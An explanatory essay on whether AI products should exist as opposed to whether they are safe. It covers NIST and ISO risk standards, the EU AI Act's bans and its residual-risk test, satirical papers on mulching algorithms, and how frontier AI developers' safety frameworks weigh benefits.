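# Whether an AI Product Should Exist and Whether It Works Safely

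## How does asking whether a product is safe differ from asking whether it should exist?

A safety review checks whether people have identified, reduced and monitored the risks of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, whatever the system is for. Governments, standards bodies and companies carry out these reviews, some before release and some after. A reviewer may test whether the system withstands attack, whether its errors affect one group more than others, whether it manipulates its users, and whether anyone would notice if it went wrong. A product can do well in a safety review without anyone having asked whether society is better off with it.

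It helps to ask four separate questions about an AI product: does it do what its provider says, is it safe, is its purpose permissible, and is society better off with it? A yes to one does not guarantee a yes to any other.

### Four questions

Efficacy is whether a system does what its provider says it does. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, covers it under the heading "valid and reliable". It defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A system can lack efficacy and still be safe and lawful, such as an app that claims to pick ripe melons from photographs but guesses no better than chance. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) reports that AI principles, policy proposals and ethics guidelines rarely mention efficacy. During the COVID-19 pandemic, critics asked whether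 new AI tools protected privacy and avoided discrimination, but for some time nobody had tested whether the tools worked.

NIST, following an international standard, defines a safe system as one that does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A delivery drone may reliably find the right address but occasionally drop a parcel on a pedestrian. It works, and its purpose is acceptable, but it is not safe. By contrast, a diagnostic program with an error rate that no city hospital would accept might still save lives in a district that has no doctor.

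The law bans some AI products because of their purpose. "Nudification" apps, for example, turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images, and an EU ban on them took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Such an app would still be banned if it ran flawlessly, resisted hackers and stored no data. The legal text, quoted by Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person who has not explicitly agreed to it. Objections to what a system is for differ from objections to its effects, although one could call these apps unsafe for the people in the pictures, and a broad enough definition of safety would include purpose. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reviewed why organisations drop AI projects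 and separated worries about effects, such as job losses, from worries about ends, such as weapons. They also found objections to how people build AI, for instance by extracting labour from communities that are already badly off.

A product may work, endanger no one and serve an acceptable purpose, yet still leave society worse off. AI tools that write job applications may be an example. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Before large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), tailored proposals helped employers identify abler workers, because tailoring took effort and abler workers could do it more easily. A proposal one standard deviation better tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less. After LLMs spread, employers' willingness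 to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailored proposals no longer predicted whether workers would complete the job successfully.

The two economists then estimated a model of the earlier market and simulated it with the written signal removed. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total surplus, the combined gain of workers and employers, fell by 1%. This loss is small and was estimated for one platform, and the simulation holds constant everything else LLMs do, including any boost to workers' productivity, so the result can't be used to judge LLMs overall. It does show how a product can cause harm without malfunctioning and without any victim a safety reviewer would think to look for.

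### Net social value

The net social value of a product is its benefits minus its harms to everyone it affects, including non-users, compared with what would happen without it. Non-users count because they can lose too. On Freelancer.com, for example, employers no longer learn much from an able programmer's proposals, even if the programmer writes every one by hand.

"What would happen without it" is rarely nothing at all. The comparison to make is with the best feasible alternative, and leaving the product unbuilt is always one of the candidates:

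net social value = (benefits − harms with the product) − (benefits − harms with the best feasible alternative)

Suppose that, compared with no tutoring, an AI tutor would bring a school 10 units of benefit and 3 units of harm. If no tutoring is the only alternative, the AI tutor's net social value is 7. If the school could instead hire human tutors for the same money, with a net gain of 9 over no tutoring, the same software has a net social value of −2.

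People can disagree about which alternatives count as "feasible". If the school could hire tutors but plainly never will, the vendor will say that the product should be compared with having no tutor. *The Green Book (2026)*, the manual that British officials use to appraise public spending and regulation, includes both kinds of comparison. Officials draw up a wide list of options, and they must always keep "business as usual", the outcome expected if the proposal does not go ahead, on the shortlist as a benchmark. The manual defines social value broadly, as all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing, and officials subtract discounted costs from discounted benefits to get a "net present social value". But it counts only UK residents, which is narrower than "everyone it affects" for a product sold worldwide. Whether anyone can produce credible figures of this sort for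 an AI product is a separate question.

Even a correct total doesn't show who gains and who loses. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the 1% fall combines a 4% loss of surplus for workers with a gain of under 1% for employers, and average wages drop by 5%. Less able workers gain jobs that more able workers lose. A total gain of 1% could include transfers just as large. The Green Book tells officials to set out effects on different groups and places, and says that government does not choose projects on benefit-cost ratios alone.

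A total of a product's good and bad effects also leaves out who had the right to decide. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a system can improve outcomes and still be illegitimate if the people subject to it do not regard its authority as rightful. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of software that classifies benefit claims correctly while claimants have no meaningful way to challenge the rule it applies. Their complaint concerns authority and would stand even if they felt no frustration, so counting their frustration as a harm would not capture it.

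Some people think certain purposes are wrong even if the benefits outweigh the harms. Suppose so many people enjoyed nudified pictures that their pleasure outweighed the distress of the people depicted. Those who rely on weighing benefits against harms will reply that the distress, fully counted, would always be greater, while those who don't will say that the pleasure should not count at all. The wording of the EU ban fits the latter view better, since it makes an exception for consent but not for benefit.

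### A Mulching Proposal

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satirical research paper that takes a wrong purpose to its extreme. It describes a fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that turns elderly people into nutrient slurry to relieve both population ageing and food shortages. When volunteers run short, the company automates the process. An algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, and a computer vision system identifies people who look older than 60. Drones then collect anyone who meets both criteria and carry them to the nearest processing centre. Focus groups dislike the plan, so the company calls in researchers, who apply fairness, accountability and transparency, a popular ethical standard for algorithms.

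To check fairness, the engineers compare results across races and genders. On 900 test images, the system marks 44.6% of white cisgender men for mulching, against 11.2% of African-American cisgender women and 1.1% of white non-binary people. The engineers add data on 3,000 more people, particularly from the groups that the system had marked less often. Every group's rate now lies between about 41% and 57%. The rate for white cisgender men is unchanged, so the fix evens out the rates by killing more people from the other groups.

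For accountability, the drone gives its target ten seconds to object, and anyone who objects reaches a human operator who can reverse the decision. Afterwards, the company sends relatives the serial numbers of the food products that contain their family member and gives them 30 days to appeal. It cannot bring the dead back, but it will supply another elderly person "of equal or greater wholesomeness" at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision and the target's score on each, and signs warn of drones in the area. The company also waives its right to sue outside auditors, and members of the public can upload their photographs to a website to see how they would fare.

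If a system can be fair, accountable and transparent but still monstrous, those properties do not make it acceptable, and a single counterexample like this one is enough to show that. In their discussion, Keyes and colleagues use an imagined critic to explain why. The critic says that auditors treat every fault as a problem of implementation, fixable with more data or better deployment, and so never ask whether murdering the elderly is wrong in principle. A defender of the standard could object that the satire uses thin versions of its ideas, since nobody thinks ten seconds with a drone counts as answerability. That is partly right, although the thinness of checklists is one of the things Keyes and colleagues are attacking.

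The mulching machine in the satire would fail a safety review under NIST's definition, because it endangers human life every time it works as intended. A reviewer could reject it without a theory of social value. The example also can't separate safety from purpose or net social value, because mulching fails on all three. AI-written job applications are a harder test for a safety review because nothing about them would alarm a reviewer.

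A sequel by Hong, Eiger and colleagues (2026), again including Keyes and Hutson, partly answers the objection about safety. *Slurry-as-a-Service* imagines a firm that sells mulching models fitted to each community's values. The models earn a safety certificate on a test of 4,000 scenarios, which checks whether a model refuses disallowed requests, resists attempts to trick it, and cites the correct clause of the community's constitution while mulching. The killing system passes a safety review, but only because the firm has defined safety as a local preference. The firm also boasts of improving on a "baseline", but every baseline system mulches people too, and the firm omits the comparison with no mulching that would have ended the discussion. In a note outside the fiction, Hong and colleagues say that not all work on aligning AI with human values is evil, but that if treating values as a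 technical problem lets systems do harm, "then perhaps this framing is not enough".

### Pasquale's two waves

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale drew the same contrast in *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability* (2019), a post on the LPE Project's blog about law and political economy. In his account, a first wave of researchers and activists works to improve existing systems, while a second wave asks whether people should use them at all and, if so, who should govern them. First-wave researchers showed that many face recognition systems identify minorities badly, and tried to raise the success rate. Second-wave critics replied that working equally well on everyone is a poor goal if police or employers often use such systems to oppress or sort people, and that it might be better to ban them or license them only for socially productive uses. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (December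 2019) described much the same split between "bias-fixers", who included most of the large technology companies, and "bias-blockers", who held that AI has no place in some high-stakes decisions.

Pasquale thought the waves were largely complementary, because critics who slow deployment give reformers time to work, but he did expect clashes. For example, someone who wants equal error rates would welcome adding more minority faces to a facial recognition database, while someone who finds the technology oppressive would see this as a deeper intrusion.

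His second wave includes several kinds of objection, and a regulator would need different evidence for each. The case against face recognition is mostly about purpose. His worry that cheap, limited mental health apps may displace skilled professionals too early is about net social value. So is his example of phone-based lending in Kenya, where a loan app can work exactly as designed and reach people whom banks ignore, yet charge as much as 100% a year.

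### The unit of assessment

Answers also depend on whether the review covers a general model that can do thousands of things, a product that a company builds on the model, a single use of that product, or a whole category of products. Galdin and Silbert's result concerns one use, writing cover letters. The same model also writes code and summarises contracts, so a loss in one labour market is weak evidence of the model's overall worth.

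The answer can also change when the question is about a whole category of products instead of a single one. If one company withdrew its cover-letter tool, applicants would switch to a rival's and employers would learn no more than before. The tool's net social value is close to zero compared with that alternative, so each developer can truthfully say that its own product makes almost no difference. The category as a whole may still do damage, because cover letters become uninformative as such tools spread.

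The EU's nudification ban judges some products by their purpose and others by their safeguards. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reports that the political agreement covers systems that companies put on the market to make nudified images, and also systems they put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. A dedicated nudification app is therefore banned whatever safeguards it has, while a general image generator may stay on sale if its safeguards are reasonable. The harm is the same in both cases, but the legal test differs because making these images is the purpose of the first product and only one possible use of the second.

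### Three kinds of instrument

Risk frameworks and impact assessments both give people an occasion to ask about a product's worth. A risk framework is a standard, law or company policy that sets out how people find, measure and manage risks. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, for instance, divides that work into the functions govern, map, measure and manage. An impact assessment is a structured document, usually written before deployment, on how a system may affect people. In the audit method from *Impact Matters!* (2026), for example, the questions for a project team include whether others could adapt the system for mass surveillance, whether it contains addictive mechanisms, and who funds it.

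Reviewers do sometimes ask about benefit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) sets out a scoring scheme for outside assessors that includes the question "Is there a realistic net benefit to the AI system?" Systems with a "reasonable and plausible" net benefit get the top marks. This tests whether the claimed benefit is believable, which is a much weaker test than comparing the system with the best alternative.

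Licensing makes a product unlawful until an authority approves it. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, propose licensing high-risk AI and stress that this moves the burden of proof to the developer. That matters most when nobody knows much about a product's effects, as is common with new ones. A voluntary framework or an impact assessment will ordinarily leave such a product on sale while the evidence comes in, whereas licensing keeps it off the market until the developer has made the case for it.

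## Do risk standards and the EU AI Act ask whether a system is worth having?

NIST tells organisations to decide whether an AI system should go ahead, but it leaves them to choose the criteria. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but most of its duties concern reducing harm, regardless of how much good a system does. The exception is a short list of banned practices, whose purposes the legislators judged themselves.

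### The NIST framework, step by step

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. In a passage on trustworthiness, NIST says these organisations share responsibility for deciding whether AI is "an appropriate or necessary tool" for a purpose, and that they should weigh a system's relative risks, costs and benefits when deciding whether to deploy it. This comes close to asking whether the system has net social value. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the outcomes to reach under each of the framework's four functions.

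Under Govern, the organisation sets its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. NIST does not prescribe a tolerance. Executives take responsibility for decisions about risk.

The Map function covers benefits. Map 1.1 calls for a record of the system's intended purposes and "potentially beneficial uses", along with its good and bad effects on individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet. Map 1.4 covers business value, Map 3.1 potential benefits, and Map 3.2 potential costs, including non-monetary ones. Map 5.1 adds the likelihood and size of each impact, beneficial or harmful. After completing Map, the organisation should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy the system.

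If the organisation decides to go ahead, it moves on to Measure, where the items cover performance and risk, including safety, security, privacy, bias and environmental impact. None of them calls for measuring the benefits recorded under Map, so the organisation can reach its next decision with test results for the risks but only its own early expectations of the benefits. NIST does note that anyone using AI to augment or replace human work needs a human baseline for comparison, which is hard to set because AI systems do tasks differently from people.

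Manage 1.1 comes closest to the question of worth. It has the organisation determine whether the system achieves its intended purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". The first part concerns efficacy, but the second is open-ended, so an organisation could consider net social value there. NIST's *Manage*, part of a companion Playbook of suggested actions, says that AI may not be the right solution to a business problem and that formally weighing a system's negative risks against its benefits is standard practice.

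Under Manage 2.1, organisations should consider viable non-AI methods, with the stated aim of reducing the size or likelihood of impacts. In the Playbook's advice on Map, NIST also suggests looking for alternatives that use no AI, or no technology at all, and would give more trustworthy outcomes. Both passages concern alternatives that are safer or more trustworthy, so they are harder to apply to a human tutor who simply teaches better than the software.

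Suppose the developer of a tool for writing job applications followed all these steps. It would record that the tool helps applicants tailor their proposals. If it was careful, it might also note under Map 5.1 that employers will learn less from the proposals they receive, as Galdin and Silbert found on Freelancer.com. Suppose the security and privacy tests then went well, and the developer found at Manage 1.1 that the tool works as intended and that customers will pay for it, so it went ahead with the launch. A second developer with the same evidence could cancel the product and would also have followed the framework.

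NIST's one fairly firm instruction to stop applies to systems that present unacceptable levels of risk, for instance because severe harms are already occurring. Development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risks. NIST gives no matching instruction for a system that does little good. Low-risk systems may get lower priority, and the job application tool would probably be one of them.

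The framework is voluntary, and an organisation may choose only some of its categories. NIST says users can likewise borrow as many or as few of the Playbook's suggestions as they like. An organisation does not have to show outsiders its answer to Manage 1.1, and a bad answer has no consequence under the framework.

NIST's first draft, from 2022, was stricter. According to a comparison chart from BSA, a trade group for software companies, it included the item "Benefits of the AI system outweigh the risks", ideally as judged by an independent third party. Under Map 3 of the final text, expected benefits and costs need only be "understood" in comparison with appropriate benchmarks, so an organisation can find that the costs are larger and still proceed. Measure 1.3 keeps some independent review by including outside assessors, or staff who did not build the system, in regular assessments. But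 those assessments cover the metrics and controls for risk, not the decision to proceed.

The softer wording is defensible because NIST was writing for organisations of every size and sector, and a single test for all of them might have been too vague to use or widely ignored. NIST also acknowledges that businesses, governments and academics are still debating how to weigh harms and costs against benefits. But the draft shows that NIST had considered a benefit test, so it probably left it out of the final tables deliberately.

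NIST is revising the framework, but the 2023 text remains current. In April 2026 it also released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of this directly affects the items on benefit, but the revision could narrow the list of harms if NIST also cuts back the item on environmental impact, where much of the harm falls on people who never use the system.

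### The ISO/IEC standards

Two international standards, both from 2023, take a similar approach. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk and adapts ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect may be good or bad. Its options for dealing with a risk include not starting the activity and taking more risk to pursue an opportunity.

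Benefits count in this scheme, but they are judged against the organisation's own objectives. A lender that aims to issue more loans can count faster approvals as a gain. If borrowers end up worse off, that counts only to the extent that the lender has made their welfare an objective, or that the law or public anger threatens its other objectives.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and routines by which an organisation runs its AI work. Organisations can seek certification from an outside auditor, which they cannot do under the NIST framework. The standard requires them to assess the possible consequences of their AI systems for individuals, groups and societies, and to take the results into account in their risk assessment. The auditor checks that an organisation has the required processes and follows them, so a company could be certified even if the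 auditor thought its product was useless or that society would be better off without it.

### Risk in the EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into tiers. It bans a few practices and places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose among applicants or that schools use to grade students. Some other systems have transparency duties, and most of the rest have very few duties. General-purpose models have their own rules and a code of practice. A tool that helps applicants write cover letters would fall outside the high-risk category for employment, which is aimed at software that employers use.

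The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. NIST's definition also includes positive consequences. Suppose two programs for sorting emergency patients each send one patient in 1,000 to the wrong queue, with equally serious results. By the Act's definition they carry the same risk, even if one halves deaths in the waiting room and the other prevents none.

The intended purpose, which the provider declares in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, helps to determine which tier the system belongs to and what the provider tests it for. For example, software that monitors students for cheating during exams is high-risk. Its provider must make it appropriately accurate at detecting cheating, but doesn't have to show that schools with the software are better off than schools that use invigilators or set a different kind of exam.

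Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will have to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them through design and safeguards. They must then judge the residual risk "acceptable", a term the Act does not define. Some deployers must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is separate from the provider's judgment of residual risk.

### What makes a residual risk acceptable?

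The word "acceptable" could allow benefits to be considered, since people often accept a risk in return for a benefit. It is less clear whether the drafters wanted that. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, compared the drafts that the EU institutions took into their final negotiations. The European Commission's version required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Much of that language came from the EU's medical devices regulation, but the Commission left out the regulation's explanation that the reduction must not adversely affect "the benefit-risk ratio". The two researchers took this omission as a sign that providers were to ignore how much safety measures reduced a system's usefulness.

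They thought this was unworkable because a developer can always add one more safeguard. Their evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost when deciding how far to reduce risk, and the standards body accepted the stricter reading. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to put the economics in a separate document, so manufacturers were evidently still weighing costs, but where regulators could no longer see it.

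Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, drawn partly from negligence law. Courts in common law countries consider how likely and how severe a harm would be, what a precaution would cost, and how much it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. They use speed limits as an example. Driving at 5 km per hour would prevent many accidents but make cars nearly pointless. Likewise, a safeguard that makes a diagnostic system much less useful may not be worth having.

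This reasoning mostly helps the provider, because it gives grounds to stop reducing risk, but it can also count against a product. Under the rules for medical devices, a manufacturer may reduce every risk as far as possible and still fail, because the device's benefits are too small to justify the remaining risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted the same to hold for AI. A system with modest benefits and a serious residual risk would then be unacceptable however well its provider had managed the risk. This reading of Article 9, the Act's article on risk management, comes closer than any other to a justification test.

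The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act partly addressed whether a system is worth having. Providers would have had to ensure that residual risk was "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and they would have weighed safety measures against a system's potential benefits. The final Act contains neither that phrase nor the wording on potential benefits. It adopts Parliament's "technically feasible" in place of the Commission's "possible". It also follows the Council, which represents the member states, in covering only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

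Applying the word "acceptable" arguably requires some idea of benefit, since there would be no reason to accept any risk from a system that did no good. One could also argue from this history that the legislators considered benefits and rejected them, but the first argument seems logically stronger. It doesn't establish how much benefit is enough or who should receive it, so a provider that writes "improves efficiency" in its file may have satisfied the requirement.

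For most high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own compliance, usually against technical standards. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call this a strong objection to their own proposal, because a company has an interest in resolving doubts cheaply. As an example of commercial pressure, they cite a January 2023 report that Google would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept to avoid falling behind OpenAI. They doubt that standards bodies are a good substitute for the provider's judgment, because technology insiders dominate these bodies, which have little experience of human rights. They propose that a public regulator issue guidance, with input from affected groups. They would also resolve uncertainty in favour of caution, and excuse a provider from a safety measure only if the measure's burden was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

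In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Martin Ebers argues more broadly that a risk-based law should compare risks with benefits, and that the AI Act largely fails to do so. People usually make this criticism on behalf of useful systems, which may face heavy duties despite their benefits. It applies equally to useless systems, which can go through the same procedure without anyone noticing they are useless.

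Ebers's criticism needs one qualification. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, the Act requires it to take into account the size and likelihood of the benefit to individuals, groups or society at large. But this assessment covers a whole category of use and affects only how strictly the law treats that category. The Commission does not have to assess whether a particular product in the category is worth having.

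Even the most generous reading of "acceptable" would fail to cover many products with negative net social value. Under Article 9, benefits matter only as a reason to accept a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so the provider of a product that poses almost no such risk has nothing to justify. The cover-letter tool could make a labour market work worse without its provider ever having to show that it has benefits.

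### Purposes the EU has banned

Article 5 of the Act instead lists prohibited practices, including certain kinds of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The legislators decided once, for everyone, that these should not be allowed. A provider can't get around an outright ban by presenting evidence of benefit, and authorities don't have to weigh each case. But the list changes slowly, because each new ban requires legislation.

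The recently added ban on nudification apps rests mainly on the rights of the person pictured, not on invalid science, since that person's consent would make the same product lawful. These apps do harm by working well, and a more convincing one would do more harm.

The legislators may have spared general image generators with reasonable safeguards partly because these have other uses that people want to keep, while a dedicated nudification app has hardly any. If so, the legislators weighed benefits when they drafted the law, and the people who apply it need not do so again.

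An older ban, in force since February 2025, covers AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, and the reasons for it are more mixed. In the Act's preamble, the legislators express serious concerns about the systems' scientific basis, because people show emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does not always show them the same way. The legislators also say that the systems are intrusive, and they cite the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students.

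The ban has no exception for accurate systems, so better science would not be enough to lift it. An employer who monitored staff with software that detected boredom perfectly would still break the law, and many people would find that more objectionable than using inaccurate software. Rights, not just invalid science, therefore seem to be much of the reason for the ban.

The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons that neither rights nor science fully explains. A therapeutic purpose doesn't make reading a face more reliable or the employee less dependent on the employer. The most natural explanation is that the legislators thought health and safety justified some intrusion and error, while monitoring mood in an office did not. The preamble doesn't include this explanation, but the exception is hard to understand without some judgment of value.

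The Act generally bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing persons or preventing an imminent threat to life. Before police use an exception, the Act explicitly requires them to compare using the system with not using it. They must consider how serious, probable and widespread the harm would be without the system, and how using it would affect the rights of everyone concerned. Ordinarily, a court or an independent authority must check this assessment and authorise the use in advance. The Act does not require the same comparison from companies that sell high-risk systems.

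### A framework that leaves society out

Some frameworks explicitly set these questions aside. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a database of AI safety risks for India, starting with education and lending. It defines a safety risk as a hazard that arises from a design flaw and makes a system depart from its intended function. Under its test for practitioners, a risk is a safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it.

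They place "cognitive atrophy, labor market disruption, or digital addiction" in a separate category, as systemic risks that technical changes alone cannot solve. They write that these may be among the gravest threats from AI but are "beyond the technical scope of this document". The document also excludes harms that a system is designed to cause, such as those of an autonomous weapon working as intended. By that rule, the mulching machine of Keyes and colleagues would present no safety risk when it mulched a person it was designed to mulch.

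The test for a safety risk helps engineers know which problems are theirs to fix, but it doesn't sort cases as neatly as the categories suggest. Addiction would count as a safety risk under the test, because a company could make an app less addictive by removing the features that keep people scrolling. Job losses and AI-written job applications fit the excluded category better, because improving the product can make society worse off. A new version that does the work more reliably may displace more people, and better writing made those proposals uninformative.

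Aggarwal and colleagues argue that in India, where the state sees AI mainly as an instrument of development, risk should include the failure to achieve public goals. Their example is a farming tool that helps large farms but not smallholders, who have poor internet connections. An assessor using this definition would have to ask what good a system does and for whom, which goes further than the AI Act's definition of risk. But the assessor would still be measuring the tool against a goal the state had already chosen. Whether the government would help smallholders more by spending the money on irrigation is a separate question, which developers could not settle by improving the software.

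## Do frontier AI safety frameworks weigh benefits?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, write their own risk frameworks. Anthropic promises to explain whether its models' benefits justify their risks. Google DeepMind considers benefits when deciding how closely to guard a model. OpenAI and Meta mention benefits mainly as the reason for building AI, and release a model once they judge its risks low enough. None of the four has announced a rule against releasing low-risk models that do too little good.

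### From threat to release

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of twelve developers. Developers usually start by identifying a catastrophe that a model might help cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon. They then set a risk threshold, which is usually a capability. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons.

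The developer tests its models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The developer then judges the risk that remains and decides whether to release the model.

A developer could consider benefits at several of these steps. It could choose a weaker safeguard because a stronger one would make the model less useful, or accept more residual risk in return for a larger benefit. Either choice would make a useful model easier to release. To identify a useless model, the developer would also have to consider benefits when the model reaches no threshold, but the process normally ends at that point. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable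 risk for further development and release.

Google DeepMind considers usefulness when it chooses safeguards. For a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks, it recommends only moderate security against theft, partly because society could adapt to a leak and tighter security would slow innovation. For a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, it recommends exceptional security even though this would slow innovation.

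The same ability often creates both the danger and the benefit. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was then preparing. It also noted that more capable models can strengthen defences as well as speed up attacks. A company can use a capability threshold to decide when to worry, but not to predict which effect will be larger.

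### Who weighs the benefits?

Google DeepMind's clearest benefit clause concerns open release, in which a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to use. When a model reaches a dangerous capability level, the company normally secures the weights to a recommended standard, but it may do less if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. Without an exception like this, it could hardly ever publish such a model's weights. But the clause can only loosen security. If open release would bring little benefit, the company can keep the weights private and still sell access to the model. An "appropriate governance function" inside Google, which the framework does not name, decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.

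Anthropic goes further, saying that its policy is partly about making sure that its models' benefits exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it has promised to explain "whether, and if so why" the benefits justify the risks. The word "whether" allows for the possibility that they don't, so a lack of benefit could in principle count against a model. Anthropic does not say what it would do in that case. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

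The comparison is also lopsided because the policy covers only catastrophic risks, while the benefits can be of any kind. For example, it can include a gain to scientists but not a loss to job applicants. Anthropic deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's social effects.

Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, weighs the benefits of the company's work against its risks. It lists what Anthropic believes it can do only as a leading developer: put extra effort into beneficial uses, make safety practices cheap enough for rivals to copy, and inform governments and the public about AI. Its examples include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and software that connects Claude to scientific literature, which more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. Anthropic concludes that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test".

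Most of this is a case for the company's existence. It doesn't show whether the world is better off with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, than without it, and it doesn't total the benefits or the costs. Anthropic also concedes that it may be speeding up AI development everywhere, because rivals learn from its models and its success attracts investment. The company says it "isn't obvious" whether faster development is good or bad overall. This could easily be Anthropic's largest effect on the world, and if nobody knows whether it is good or bad, the cost-benefit test is much less reliable than it sounds. Anthropic does call the effect a meaningful caveat, and says it may have to rely more on the section on benefits if risks rise.

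Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its August 2026 report, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. This time the benefits included delaying the wide release of a powerful model, refusing some surveillance and weapons uses, and supporting safety laws. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the report and could see both sides, wrote, "Obviously they cannot be objective about this." The same is true of any company that judges its own benefits. The Trust can request an outside review but had not done so. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to say whether they disagree with any of a report's key claims, so they could challenge the conclusion about benefits, although the other subjects they must cover are mostly about risk.

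OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens with the company's mission of benefiting all of humanity, but its test for releasing a model is about harm. If a model has a dangerous capability, OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase the company said it had clarified in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Benefits have no set place in this test, so they can't officially excuse a weak safeguard, and a harmless model can pass the test even if it is useless. In a separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

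Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, begins with the aim of giving everyone "personal superintelligence" to direct towards what they value. This leaves users to decide what is worth having, while Meta manages catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta says it will release models only when they meet the framework's standards, and doesn't mention weighing benefits. It also promises to publish the reasons for its release decisions, and could discuss benefits there.

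In its earlier framework, quoted in TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*, Meta gave AI's "tremendous potential for benefits to society" as the reason to develop advanced systems. Advanced AI as a whole may well have that potential, but a company that starts from this premise has no obvious point at which to ask whether its next model does too.

### When rivals release similar models

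The companies more readily compare a model with the alternatives when they assess risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with high-risk capabilities and weaker safeguards. It must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* attributes the clause to growing competitive pressure.

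Google DeepMind likewise considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if a similarly capable one is already available with few safeguards. Similarly, the most serious threshold in Meta's earlier framework applied to models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a Meta model could have fallen below it if a rival had an equally capable one.

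Anthropic used to be stricter. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that the company had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research, if necessary, when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. It makes no such promise for when a careless rival is close behind, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

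Benefits get the most attention when Anthropic relies on its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead while the risk from the whole industry is high. It must then analyse the competition, set out the benefits, "if any", of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

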